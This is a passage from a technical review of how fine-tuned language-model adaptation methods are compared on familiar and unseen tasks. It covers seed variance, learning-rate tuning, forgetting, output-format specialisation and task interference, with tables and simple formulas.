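| TA-LoRA with POEM, minus TA-LoRA | +2.00 | −0.30 |
| MPT with POEM, minus TA-LoRA | +0.57 | −2.15 |
| T²ARD minus MPT | +0.99 | −1.21 |
| POEM minus MPT | +0.54 | −2.21 |

On unseen tasks, for example, POEM alone scores 72.69 and MPT 72.15, while on unseen data they score 77.04 and 79.25. Zhang and colleagues show standard deviations only as error bars in figures, without the numbers needed to compare these gaps with run-to-run variation. The ± figures in the TA-LoRA paper are a rough substitute. Even assuming, favourably, that runs vary independently across datasets, a difference between two single runs would have to exceed about 1.3 points on unseen tasks and 0.8 on unseen data to be clearly more than noise.

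In each of the four comparisons, only one of the two differences is large enough by this standard, so none is an established reversal. Adding POEM to TA-LoRA seems to help on unseen tasks, but the loss of 0.30 on unseen data could easily be chance. MPT seems to do better than POEM on unseen data, while the two score about the same on unseen tasks.

The unseen-data scores for POEM and for T²ARD alone come from the evenly spaced baseline rows discussed earlier, so the last two comparisons in the table are not reliable evidence. TA-LoRA's scores in the table are 73.33 and 82.91, but the supplement lists 73.34 and 82.91 for SyCo without TA-LoRA. These are different systems, so one pair of scores may be mislabeled.

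The supplement also reports that SyCo scores 0.65 points higher on unseen data with Llama 3.1 as its base model than with Qwen3, but 0.06 points lower on unseen tasks. The order of the two base models therefore changes between the scores, but the reversal is too small to guide the choice of base model.

### Image classifiers on familiar and new tasks

The clearest evidence that the order of methods can change comes from image classification. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) studied methods that train on many small tasks so that they can learn new ones from a few labelled examples. In a typical task, the model receives five labelled images from each of five classes, then classifies other images from those classes.

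Standard benchmarks build the training tasks from one set of classes and the test tasks from another. miniImageNet, for instance, has 64 training classes and 20 test classes. Setlur and colleagues point out that the test tasks then come from a different distribution even if the classes are split at random, because a random split of classes is not a random split of tasks. Researchers had justified many methods by assuming that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, then tested them on benchmarks where this is false.

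To test the assumption directly, Setlur and colleagues built two benchmarks in which the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In one, each task is to recognise characters in one person's handwriting, and the test uses new writers from the same population. In the other, each task imitates a shopper's preferences by asking for shoes with a particular pair of attributes. They compared four methods. Prototypical networks assign an image to the class whose average features are nearest, two methods fit a simple classifier (ridge regression or a support vector machine) to learned features, and FO-MAML learns starting weights that are easy to fine-tune.

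| Method | Handwriting, familiar distribution | Shoes, familiar distribution | miniImageNet, new classes | Shoes, new attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.72 | 86.58 | 76.22 | 74.67 |
| Ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 77.20 | 73.50 |
| Support vector machine | 94.22 | 85.12 | 77.72 | 72.84 |
| FO-MAML | n/a | 80.14 | 75.96 | 68.12 |

The first three methods rank in reverse order on miniImageNet compared with the familiar shoe tasks. Differences in image type might explain this, so Setlur and colleagues also tested familiar and new classes within the same benchmarks. For the familiar classes, they made new tasks from images the models had not seen, which they either found unused or held back from training. The ranking still changed between familiar and new classes. Two methods that relied on ordinary supervised pretraining did best on new classes but worse than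 the best of the others on familiar ones.

Some training choices also had opposite effects on the two scores. FO-MAML did better on familiar classes with a higher learning rate and on new classes with a lower one. Training prototypical networks on tasks with more classes than the test tasks, or always using the same labelled examples for a class, could raise scores on new classes but lower them on familiar ones.

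The table's last column shows that when Setlur and colleagues changed the shoe attributes between training and test, the methods ranked in the same order as on the familiar tasks. New tasks therefore do not consistently favour one method, and a ranking from one collection of new tasks may not apply to another. The study also compares image classifiers on familiar and new task distributions, so it is only an analogy for language models on shifted data and new tasks.

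Setlur and colleagues also measured how often a small set of test classes ranks two models in the wrong order. They compared two trained models, whose true accuracies over 120 classes differed by 0.5 points, on 100 random sets of 20 classes. The worse model scored higher on 15% of the sets, and another 25% exaggerated the better model's lead by more than 0.5 points. They evaluated the models on 20,000 tasks from each set, so nearly all of this variation came from the choice of classes.

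When the 20 classes came from a larger pool of 552, the wrong model won in 20% of the sets. A true difference of 1 point instead of 0.5 reduced this to 10%. With 160 classes instead of 20, the wrong model won in none of the sets. Training on more classes also helped. The same problem affects a comparison of language models on eight datasets, and adding more test questions from those datasets would not solve it.

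### Averages that don't measure the same thing

TA-LoRA's average is 9.1 points lower on "Unseen Task" than on "Unseen Data". The two averages come from different datasets, so the drop can't be attributed to the new tasks alone. TNews, for example, has 15 labels and would be harder than a two-label dataset even for a model trained on it. The size of the drop is also a poor measure of generalisation, because prompt tuning has the smallest drop of the eight methods, 6.7 points, but scores lowest on both tests.

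As with shifted data, subtracting the base model's scores shows how much adaptation helped, and comparing with a model trained on the target shows how much performance was lost because the target was unseen. Comparing one method's lead over another, as in the calculations above, also removes most of the effect of dataset difficulty because both methods are tested on the same data.

Both TA-LoRA averages also combine accuracy on five datasets with F1 on three. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In reading comprehension it gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one, so a one-point gain in F1 doesn't mean one more correct answer in a hundred. TA-LoRA's lead over MPT looks different when the two measures are separated.

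| Measure | Lead on "Unseen Data" | Lead on "Unseen Task" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five datasets | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| F1, three datasets | 2.6 | 0.3 |

On new tasks, nearly all of the lead is in accuracy. The F1 group has only three datasets, so this may reflect the particular datasets more than the measure, but the combined average hides the difference. The simplest remedy is to report a separate average for each measure. The SyCo paper calls all its scores accuracy, including those on datasets that the TA-LoRA paper scores by F1, so its readers can't calculate separate averages themselves.

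Equal gains in points can also be unequal achievements. TA-LoRA gains 5.4 points over MPT on TNews and 5.7 on LCQMC. Random guessing would score about 7% on TNews and 50% on LCQMC if the labels were balanced. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the gains are about 6% and 11%. On AFQMC, MPT already scores 91.8, so no method could beat it by more than 8.2 points. An evaluator can calculate

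$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}$$

for each accuracy dataset and check whether the ranking stays the same. If it changes, the ranking depends on how much weight a point gets at different levels. (The formula still treats 100 as attainable, which is wrong where the labels contain errors.)

Relative percentages add to the confusion. Zhang and colleagues report that TA-LoRA outperforms prompt tuning by about 13.6% on "Unseen Data" and 11.4% on "Unseen Task". These percentages are relative to prompt tuning's scores, and the absolute differences are 10.0 and 7.6 points.

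### Tuning every method

A new method often looks better because its developers tuned its settings more than those of the baselines. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is especially important. *Learning Rate Matters* examined 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

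The researchers then compared plain LoRA with nine variants over learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. On mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ten methods' best accuracies were within 0.84 points of one another, and the top two differed by 0.02. Across all the models and tasks, the peak scores of well-tuned methods were within 1% to 2% of one another. Earlier papers had reported much larger advantages, such as 37.2% for one variant over LoRA on commonsense reasoning.

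The best learning rate can differ tenfold between methods because they start training at points where the loss has different curvature. In one dimension, if the loss has curvature $\lambda$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. Training diverges when $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$, so higher curvature requires a smaller learning rate. The study measured the largest curvature for several variants and found it much higher for PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA than for plain LoRA, which is consistent with their lower best learning rates.

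Other settings can shift the best learning rate again. One experiment in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* used a high rank and a large scaling factor, which multiplies LoRA's low-rank update. Plain LoRA and LoRA-GA reached the same best score of 51.30 on a coding test, but LoRA-GA needed a learning rate five times as high. Testing both methods at only one of these learning rates could have made one look better, even though their best scores were equal.

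Neither LoRA study compares methods on both familiar and unseen tasks. The FO-MAML result suggests that the learning rate that is best for one score may be worse for the other. If the method in one paper is tuned for source tasks and the method in another for new tasks, their ranking may reverse between the two scores even if their underlying abilities are the same. Equal tuning therefore also means choosing settings by the same score for every method, over a range wide enough that the best value is not at its edge. Publishing both scores for every trial would let readers see whether a reversal persists across settings. Neither the TA-LoRA paper nor the SyCo paper describes how its baselines were tuned.

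### Seeds, questions and datasets

Two training runs with identical settings can give different scores because the random seed affects the initial values and the order of the examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and reported variances in accuracy of 18.2 on RTE, 12.8 on COPA and 12.2 on MultiRC, or standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points. The study found that no seed, including the popular 42, was consistently better than the others.

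Large models are not exempt. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights using LoRA and found more variation between seeds than any change to the data or training recipe produced. It estimates that a reliable comparison would need about 11 seeds per condition for its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. These figures fit the standard approximation for the number of runs $R$ per method,

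$$R\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Not every measure was so unstable, since the share of the model's reasoning written in Greek was the same for all three seeds.

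Confirming POEM's 0.30-point loss on unseen data would take between 14 and 95 runs of each method, given the range of standard deviations estimated from TA-LoRA's ± figures. That many runs would rarely be worthwhile, so it would be more sensible to report that POEM has no clear effect on that test.

An interval calculated from one run does not include variation between seeds, however many questions the test has. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a benchmark for Bashkir, acknowledges this limitation in its main LoRA-type experiments, which used a single seed and calculated intervals by resampling the test examples. Two of the adapted models scored 0.736 and 0.709, a difference that was not significant even without accounting for variation between seeds ($p=0.183$ after Holm's correction). The paper recommends at least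 three seeds for such close comparisons.

Questions, runs and datasets each contribute to the uncertainty of an average lead. If runs vary independently across datasets, its variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{DR}+\frac{\omega^2}{DN},$$

where $D$ is the number of datasets, $R$ the number of runs per method and $N$ the number of questions per dataset. The true lead varies between datasets with variance $\tau^2$, a method's score on one dataset varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and the difference between two methods on a single question has variance $\omega^2$. More questions reduce only the last term, and more runs reduce only the middle one. Only more datasets reduce $\tau^2/D$.

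The difference between TA-LoRA and MPT on new tasks varies so much across datasets that a 2.6-point lead with the same spread would need about 29 datasets for its interval to exclude zero. Running more seeds on the same eight datasets would give a more precise comparison on those datasets, but it would add almost no evidence about other new tasks.

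## Choosing source tasks, and the cost of specialising in them

Even when two methods really rank in opposite orders on the two scores, the only reason may be how much each was trained. As training continues to improve performance on the source tasks, it can stop improving performance on new tasks and then start to reduce it. A model with one parameter can show how this happens.

### A model with one parameter

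Let the parameter $w$ start at 0, its value in the base model. The source tasks have the loss $(w-1)^2$ and a new task has the loss $(w-0.3)^2$. Source training moves $w$ towards 1.

| $w$ | Source loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 |

Both losses fall until $w$ reaches 0.3. After that, the source loss keeps falling while the new-task loss rises, returning to its starting value at 0.6. Any further training leaves the model worse at the new task than the base model was.

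Suppose method A trains until $w=0.9$ and method B stops at 0.5. A has a source loss of 0.01 and a new-task loss of 0.36, while B has 0.25 and 0.04. A is better on the source task and B is better on the new task, although the two methods differ only in how far they moved the same parameter.

The gradients show when this will happen. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the source loss and $g_n$ that of the new-task loss, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the sources changes the new-task loss by about

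$$-\eta\, g_s\cdot g_n.$$

The new task benefits as long as the product is positive. Here it is positive up to $w=0.3$ and negative from there to 1. The same expression holds for a large model, with vectors in place of single numbers.

Unlike the toy model, a real model has billions of parameters, so training can often improve the source tasks by changing weights that hardly affect the new one. The best value for the new task could also lie above 1, where more source training would always help, or below 0, where it never would. The new-task loss in the toy model can't rise and then fall, but Ren and colleagues saw instruction following get worse after one epoch and recover by the eighth. The toy model also has only a loss, while a real score depends partly on whether the answer is in the right format.

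### Forgetting general abilities

Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the base model had. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on mathematics or medicine, then tested them on that domain and on three general benchmarks for instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table gives the results for supervised training; reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. The LoRA columns give the range over four ranks.

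| Model and training domain | Domain score: base | Full | LoRA | General score: base | Full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 35.3 | 50.6 | 42.3–45.4 | 47.0 | 34.2 | 34.9–41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 46.4 | 53.6 | 47.1–49.5 | 47.0 | 34.4 | 34.9–36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 27.8 | 33.9 | 24.1–25.9 | 53.0 | 39.8 | 35.8–37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medicine | 41.4 | 44.3 | 36.9–39.3 | 53.0 | 26.0 | 28.0–31.8 |

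Full fine-tuning has the higher domain score in all four rows, and LoRA has the higher general score in three. In those three rows, the better method depends on which score is used, as with A and B in the toy example. On Llama with mathematics, LoRA does worse on both scores. On Llama, it also scores below the base model in the domain it was trained on, which suggests a badly chosen setting more than a conservative method.

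Some of the measured forgetting may reflect the general tests' context limit of 1,024 tokens rather than a lost ability. The mathematics training data consist of long worked solutions, so a model trained on them could learn to write at length and reach the limit before giving its answer.

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, point out that Huang and colleagues compared adapters at the same learning rate, with one run per configuration. Li and colleagues compared six adapter methods, choosing the learning rate separately for each and training with three seeds, but they didn't include full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting by how much less probable Wikipedia text became under the adapted model.

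Adapters with similar task scores often forgot different amounts. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on code raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 1.1% with LoRA and about 4.4% with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the largest components of each weight matrix. PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher than LoRA on one coding test and 0.9 points lower on the other. The two studies disagree about orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the weight matrices instead of adding to them. Huang and colleagues found that it gave the best balance of learning and forgetting, but Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage over LoRA. Their tuning makes their comparison of adapters fairer, though a small rise in perplexity is not the same as failing at a task.

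A model can also forget little because it learned little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, now a very old model, on several tasks one after another. Scores on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more. Similarly, in *GeRe* (2025), LoRA forgot less when the model learned 15 tasks in sequence but did slightly worse when it learned them together.

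Training only a few parameters does not guarantee that a model avoids forgetting, either. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that plain LoRA training could severely damage Qwen models even with a very small dataset and few steps. Forgetting remains a practical problem. In late 2026, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested a remedy on 19 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models.

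A lower score doesn't prove that the ability is gone from the weights. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, recorded which internal units were active as pretrained and medically tuned models read 100 million tokens of medical articles. Within each model family, the pretrained and tuned models activated largely the same units. The ability may therefore remain while something prevents the model from using it, although activity on medical text is weak evidence about an ability such as translation.

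### Attachment to the output format

The form of the answers in training can block an ability that a model still has. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a multilingual model with 13 billion weights on RTE, an inference dataset whose answers are all "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of the trivia questions. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of the texts it was asked to translate into German.

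To find out when the model learns the format, the researchers shuffled the RTE labels. The shuffled data have the right output format but no link between question and answer, so their gradient contains only what the model can learn about format. At the first step, this gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the ordinary training gradient, with a cosine close to 1. By step 400 the cosine had dropped to about 0.2, which shows that the model had learned the format before most of the task.

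Their remedy, ProMoT, puts the format in a removable prompt of 100 vectors. They first freeze the model and train the prompt on the source task, then freeze the prompt and train the model's weights with it still attached. The user removes the prompt for a task with a different format.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (source task) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
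| CB (inference, similar format) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |

TriviaQA returned to the base model's level, so ordinary fine-tuning had not destroyed the knowledge needed for it. Translation recovered only half of its already low score, so some of that loss may be real forgetting. On CB, whose answers resemble RTE's, ordinary fine-tuning got four more questions right than ProMoT. The test has only 56 questions, but the difference grew to eight when the prompt included four worked examples. An evaluator whose "unseen tasks" all had true-or-false answers could therefore have ranked ordinary fine-tuning above ProMoT.

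Adding a second source task with a different format helped a lot. When Wang and colleagues trained on RTE and English-to-French translation together, without ProMoT, the TriviaQA score was 15.76 instead of 0.15. But German translation still fell to 0.88 and summaries to 0.44. Their samples suggest why. A model trained only on French translation answered a request for German in French. The mixture had taught the model to switch between two formats, but not to follow whatever format the user asks for.

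These experiments are several years old, and a modern chat model is unlikely to answer every trivia question with "True". But the same mechanism can still occur in newer models, because it requires only training data in which every answer looks alike, and many developers still adapt models on a single classification task.

### Interference between tasks, and model size

Adding source tasks has another drawback, since they can conflict with one another. If the one-parameter model is given a second source task with its optimum at $w=-0.2$, the average source loss is lowest at $w=0.4$, halfway between the two optima. Each source task then has a loss of 0.36, while the new task has a loss of only 0.01. Adding the second source task has raised the loss on the first and lowered it on the new task. A larger model could avoid the compromise by using different weights for each source.

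In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN by training a model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets phrased as instructions. To study the effect of model size, they trained five models on about 40 of the tasks and tested them on three held-out task types. This instruction tuning improved the models with 68 and 137 billion weights and harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the source tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

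They didn't test that explanation directly, and 8 billion weights is not a general threshold. In *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained T5-Large, which has under a billion weights, on 619 tasks. It got better at held-out tasks when the prompt contained worked examples, but worse at learning those tasks through further fine-tuning. When both were fine-tuned on up to 40 labelled examples, the pretrained model learned faster and reached higher scores than the instruction-tuned one.

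More data per source task hurt on both counts. The model did better on held-out tasks with 10 examples per source task (6,190 in all) than with up to 5,000 (about 1.5 million in all). If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, the larger sets also meant far more training steps, so the cause may be the overshoot seen in the toy example rather than the amount of data. Mueller and colleagues also compared several ways of sampling from large and small source tasks. The sampling schemes that gave the best results on the source tasks also gave the best results on new tasks, so there was no trade-off between the two in that comparison. Schemes that undertrained or overtrained the model on the small tasks gave worse results on new ones.

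A multi-task model may reduce such conflicts by separating the tasks internally. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, tuned a 32-layer Llama 2 model on more than 60 tasks and compared its internal representations with those of models tuned on one task each. In the first nine layers, the multi-task model resembled the single-task models less than the untuned model did, which suggests that these layers hold features many tasks share. From layer 10 on, it closely resembled each single-task model on that model's task. This fits the idea that a large enough model can keep tasks separate, but similar representations don't prove that the tasks aren't interfering with each other.

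### More sources, or a different mixture

In OPT-IML, more source tasks helped with new datasets and new task types but not with new examples. Iyer and colleagues tested this on a model with 30 billion weights, using sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 training tasks, each containing the smaller ones. Scores on the source tasks stayed level even as the training set gained more closely related tasks. At this size, the added tasks did not visibly interfere with the source tasks, but an evaluator who looked only at the source tasks would have concluded that the extra ones were useless.

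Adding whole categories gave a less clear result. Performance on unseen tasks improved when the prompt had no examples but tended to decline when it had five. The smallest set, with four categories, already covered 673 tasks, so there may have been little left to gain.

The mixture of training data mattered as well as the number of tasks. Mixing the collections in proportion to their size made Super-NaturalInstructions 71% of the examples. The researchers tried ten mixtures and chose the one shown on the right for their final models.

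| | Original mixture | Chosen mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Share from Super-NaturalInstructions | 71% | 25% |
| Share from PromptSource | 18% | 45% |
| Share from the FLAN collection | 5% | 20% |
| Held-out FLAN tasks, no examples | 79.2 | 88.8 |
| Held-out FLAN tasks, five examples | 74.4 | 83.6 |
| Held-out reasoning tasks, five examples | 23.4 | 13.1 |
| New datasets from Super-NaturalInstructions, no examples | 69.3 | 63.0 |
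| FLAN source tasks, no examples | 85.8 | 86.1 |

The FLAN and reasoning tasks were both absent from training, and the change raised the score on one by 9.6 points and lowered the score on the other by 10.3. Averaging the two scores would have hidden both effects. Scores on the source tasks stayed nearly the same.

The held-out "FLAN tasks" may be a single task. The evaluators used at most 250 examples per task, and every held-out FLAN score in the ten mixtures is a multiple of 0.4, as it would be for one task with 250 questions. If so, the gain is 24 more right answers on one task. That is about three standard errors, so it is probably not chance, but it is weak evidence about new tasks in general.

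The drop in reasoning may have more to do with format than with reasoning. The reference answers write out each step, and the score measures how much the model's text overlaps with them. A model that gives only the final answer, even a correct one, gets almost nothing. Without examples in the prompt, all ten mixtures scored between 2.5 and 3.0, as one would expect from models that skip the steps. With five examples, the score tended to be lower the larger PromptSource's share was, with a correlation of about −0.85 across the ten mixtures. If answers in PromptSource are mostly short, training on more of them would make the model less likely to copy the longer form in the prompt. (The correlation is one of several that could be computed from the table, so it is a lead to follow up and not a finding.)

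Another of their experiments supports this reading. When 1% to 4% of the training data came from datasets with written-out reasoning, the score on two held-out reasoning tasks rose from 12.2 to 31.6. The 1% share gave the largest gains overall. Several other unseen task types also improved, so the form of the data may not fully explain the gains. Mixing in up to 10% of ordinary pretraining text also improved results on unseen tasks, while 50% worsened them. The improvement suggests that forgetting was also part of the harm from specialising.

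### What a single source dataset passes on

When a model is trained on over a thousand source tasks, nobody can tell which one caused an effect. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* instead uses LoRA to tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset at a time, normally with 10,000 examples, and tests each of the nine resulting models on all the tasks. Excluding each model's score on its own task, 49 of the 80 scores were higher than the base model's and 31 were lower.

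Similarity in subject matter was a poor guide to which scores rose. The base model solved 9.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Training on Goat, a set of arithmetic questions with short answers, raised this to 13.4%, but training on computer code raised it to 19.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to output length, since the code examples are about as long as worked solutions to mathematics problems. After training on code, the model's answers on other tasks were between its earlier answers and the code examples in length. But code also differs from arithmetic in many other ways, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of length by training on the same solutions with the steps cut out.

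A cleaner comparison varies the label balance of the source data. Flipkart, a set of product reviews, is 81.2% positive. The researchers made a second version in which half the reviews were negative, trained a model on each, and tested both on IMDB's film reviews, half of which are positive. The model trained on the original version scored 77.2% and the one trained on the balanced version scored 57.8%, against 51.5% for the base model. Balancing the labels is usually good practice, but here it removed most of the improvement over the base model. The model trained on balanced data labelled too many film reviews negative. This may be because it learned to associate length with negative sentiment, since Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones.

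The study also reports that balancing raised the score on a toxicity test from 39.1% to 50.1%. But the same unbalanced model scores 49.1% in the main results, which would reduce the gain to one point. Half of the texts in the test are toxic, so guessing would score 50%. None of the eight models trained on other data scored above 51.1%. Seven of them beat the base model's 38.5%, probably because they had learned to give a usable answer rather than to recognise toxicity.

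The same caution applies to Flipkart as a test. Training on IMDB raised the Flipkart score from 63.6% to 85.6%, but always answering "positive" would score 81.2%. The model trained on MNLI, an inference dataset with "neutral" as one of its labels, scored 5.9%. Flipkart is 4.9% neutral, so that model may have answered "neutral" almost every time, which a table of predicted labels would confirm or rule out.

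Each score seems to come from a single training run, and the study gives two sets of scores for the model trained on Amazon reviews. That model gets 40.0% on Flipkart in one table and 15.9% in another, and the study doesn't explain the discrepancy. Small differences in the matrix are therefore weak evidence. The drop from 77.2% to 57.8% is larger than most, but that experiment also needs to be repeated.

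### Telling the mechanisms apart

Forgetting, specialisation to the format and interference all lower a score, but they need different remedies. Three measurements that take fairly little compute help to distinguish them.

The evaluator already needs the base model's score to measure the gain from adaptation, and that score also shows whether the model had any ability to lose. If the adapted model scores lower, source training did some harm. Comparing both scores with chance can help explain the drop. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, its score on a true-or-false test fell from 49.7%, about what guessing would give, to 0%. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the answer format, as it did for the clinical tasks that scored close to zero.

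Counting format errors makes this precise. Let $e$ be the share of answers in an unusable form and $a$ the accuracy of the rest, so that the score is

$$S=(1-e)\,a.$$

Suppose the booking site's base model is asked to name the language of each review. 5% of its answers are unusable and 80% of the rest are correct, for a score of 76%. After sentiment training, the score is 48%. If 40% of the answers are now "positive" or "negative" and 80% of the rest are still correct, the whole loss comes from answering in the wrong format. If only 4% are unusable and accuracy on the rest has dropped to 50%, the model has become worse at identifying languages. This split is approximate, because the questions that still get usable answers may be the easier ones.

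The evaluator can confirm a format problem by taking the model's most likely answer from the allowed ones, as T0's developers did. If this brings the score back to the base model's level, the ability survived. Users will still receive the unusable answers, though, so both scores are worth reporting. Neither check would catch a model that, like Martin and Roger's classifier, answers the old question in a valid form.

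Detecting interference between source tasks requires an extra training run. The evaluator trains a model on one source task alone, using the same examples of that task as in the joint run, and compares its score on the task with the joint model's. A lower joint score, with no increase in format errors, suggests that the other source tasks interfered. To check for interference on a new task, the evaluator can retrain with one source task left out at a time and see whether the score on the new task rises.

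Scoring checkpoints throughout training shows when the damage happened. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model specialised in the source task's format within a few hundred steps, while its source score was still climbing. In the toy example, overshoot instead produces an early gain on the new task followed by a slow decline. Huang and colleagues found signs of overshoot in their models, where scaling a finished update back towards the base model often gave a better combination of domain and general scores than the final checkpoint.

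The same checkpoints can also show whether a rank reversal reflects the methods or only the amount of training. The evaluator plots the new-task score against the source score for every checkpoint of each method. Methods A and B from the toy example would lie on one curve, and stopping A earlier would give B's scores. Wang and colleagues drew such a plot over 20,000 steps of translation training. At the same source score, ProMoT had a higher new-task score than ordinary fine-tuning, so stopping ordinary fine-tuning earlier would not have matched it.

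## Keeping, changing and combining what was learned from the sources

After source training, a developer has to decide how much of what was learned to keep for each target. The booking site could apply its sentiment adapter to tweets unchanged, retrain part of it, or combine it with adapters for other tasks. Every method that draws on several sources makes this choice in some way. Reuse may suit source tasks on shifted data, where the labelling rule stays the same, while new tasks may need more change. If so, this could explain some rank reversals.

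A simple model makes the hypothesis more precise. Suppose the loss on a target is the squared distance between the model's weights and the best weights for that target. If the source solution is at distance $D$ from the best weights, keeping it costs $D^2$. Learning a correction from $n$ target examples leaves an error of about $v/n$, where $v$ is larger when the examples are noisier. Change therefore pays when

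$$D^2>\frac{v}{n}.$$

Let $v$ be 16, and let $D^2$ be 0.1 for sentiment in tweets and 2 for language identification. With 32 examples, the correction leaves an error of 0.5, which is above 0.1 but below 2, so the site should keep its solution for tweets and change it for language identification. With 320 examples, the error is 0.05, which is below both values of $D^2$, so the site should change its solution for both. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore gives the method equally good information about both targets. Under this model, a new dataset very similar to a source should also behave much like shifted data.

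### Choosing stored prompts, then tuning them

MP2 is useful for testing the hypothesis because it reuses first and changes afterwards. Sun and colleagues store eight prompts and give each task a router, which in MP2 is a row of eight on-off switches $w_k$. The model receives the combination

$$p=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}w_k\,p_k,\qquad w_k\in\{0,1\},$$

so there are 256 possible settings. (During training the switches take values in between, which lets gradient descent adjust them.) The deep version has a separate set of prompts and switches for each of 24 layers. When the researchers grouped the 38 source tasks by their switches in the shallow version, all the sentiment tasks ended up in one group, so the switches had captured something about the type of task.

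For each target, the first stage starts from a random router and trains only the switches (8 numbers in the shallow version, 192 in the deep one). The second stage holds the switches fixed and tunes the selected prompts. Both stages use the same few labelled target examples, and neither changes the base model.

Sun and colleagues plotted the shallow version's score on the development set through both stages for two datasets. The score peaked in stage one on BQ, a source task, but improved further in stage two on LCQMC, a new dataset. This is what the hypothesis predicts, and the comparison is well matched because both datasets test question matching. But each development set has only 32 examples, so a single answer changes the score by about 3 points.

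The test scores on "Unseen Data", here meaning new examples of source tasks, are less clear. They come from black-box tuning, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients.

| "Unseen Data" | Router only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow MP2, average | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| Deep MP2, average | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Shallow MP2, BQ | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| Shallow MP2, Amazon | 62.5 | 58.5 |
| Shallow MP2, CMNLI | 63.4 | 66.4 |
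| Deep MP2, CMNLI | 74.2 | 76.3 |

In the shallow version, training only the router gives a slightly higher average than using both stages, an advantage Sun and colleagues note only for "Unseen Data". Nearly all of it comes from Amazon, where the standard deviations between seeds were 3.9 and 5.1 points. Without Amazon, the two averages differ by 0.1. On CMNLI, also a source task, stage two helped both versions, but by no more than the variation between seeds. The safest conclusion is that stage two adds little on source tasks. It also makes tuning slower. On BQ, the shallow version took 1.1 minutes with stage one alone and 7.7 with both.

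Keeping the stored prompts separate helped on both tracks. Sun and colleagues also trained SPoT, which has a single prompt, on the same 38 tasks. With ordinary gradient training, shallow MP2 scored 8.6 points higher than SPoT on "Unseen Data" and 6.0 higher on "Unseen Task". Some of that gain may come from the fact that MP2 can tune up to eight times as many parameters as SPoT.

### What SyCo keeps and what it resets

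SyCo makes the choice inside the source adapter that it copies for each target. It writes the low-rank update as a sum of $r$ components,

$$\Delta W=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top},$$

where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors and $\sigma_j$ is a learned coefficient. It ranks the components by the size of $\sigma_j$ and freezes the top 90%, which continue to contribute to the output. It sets the other coefficients to zero and trains only those components on the target.

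A component with a large coefficient is not necessarily important. Doubling $u_j$ and halving $\sigma_j$ leaves the update unchanged but can move the component down the ranking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a coefficient's size depends on how one writes the update, and they rely on experiments to justify the rule.

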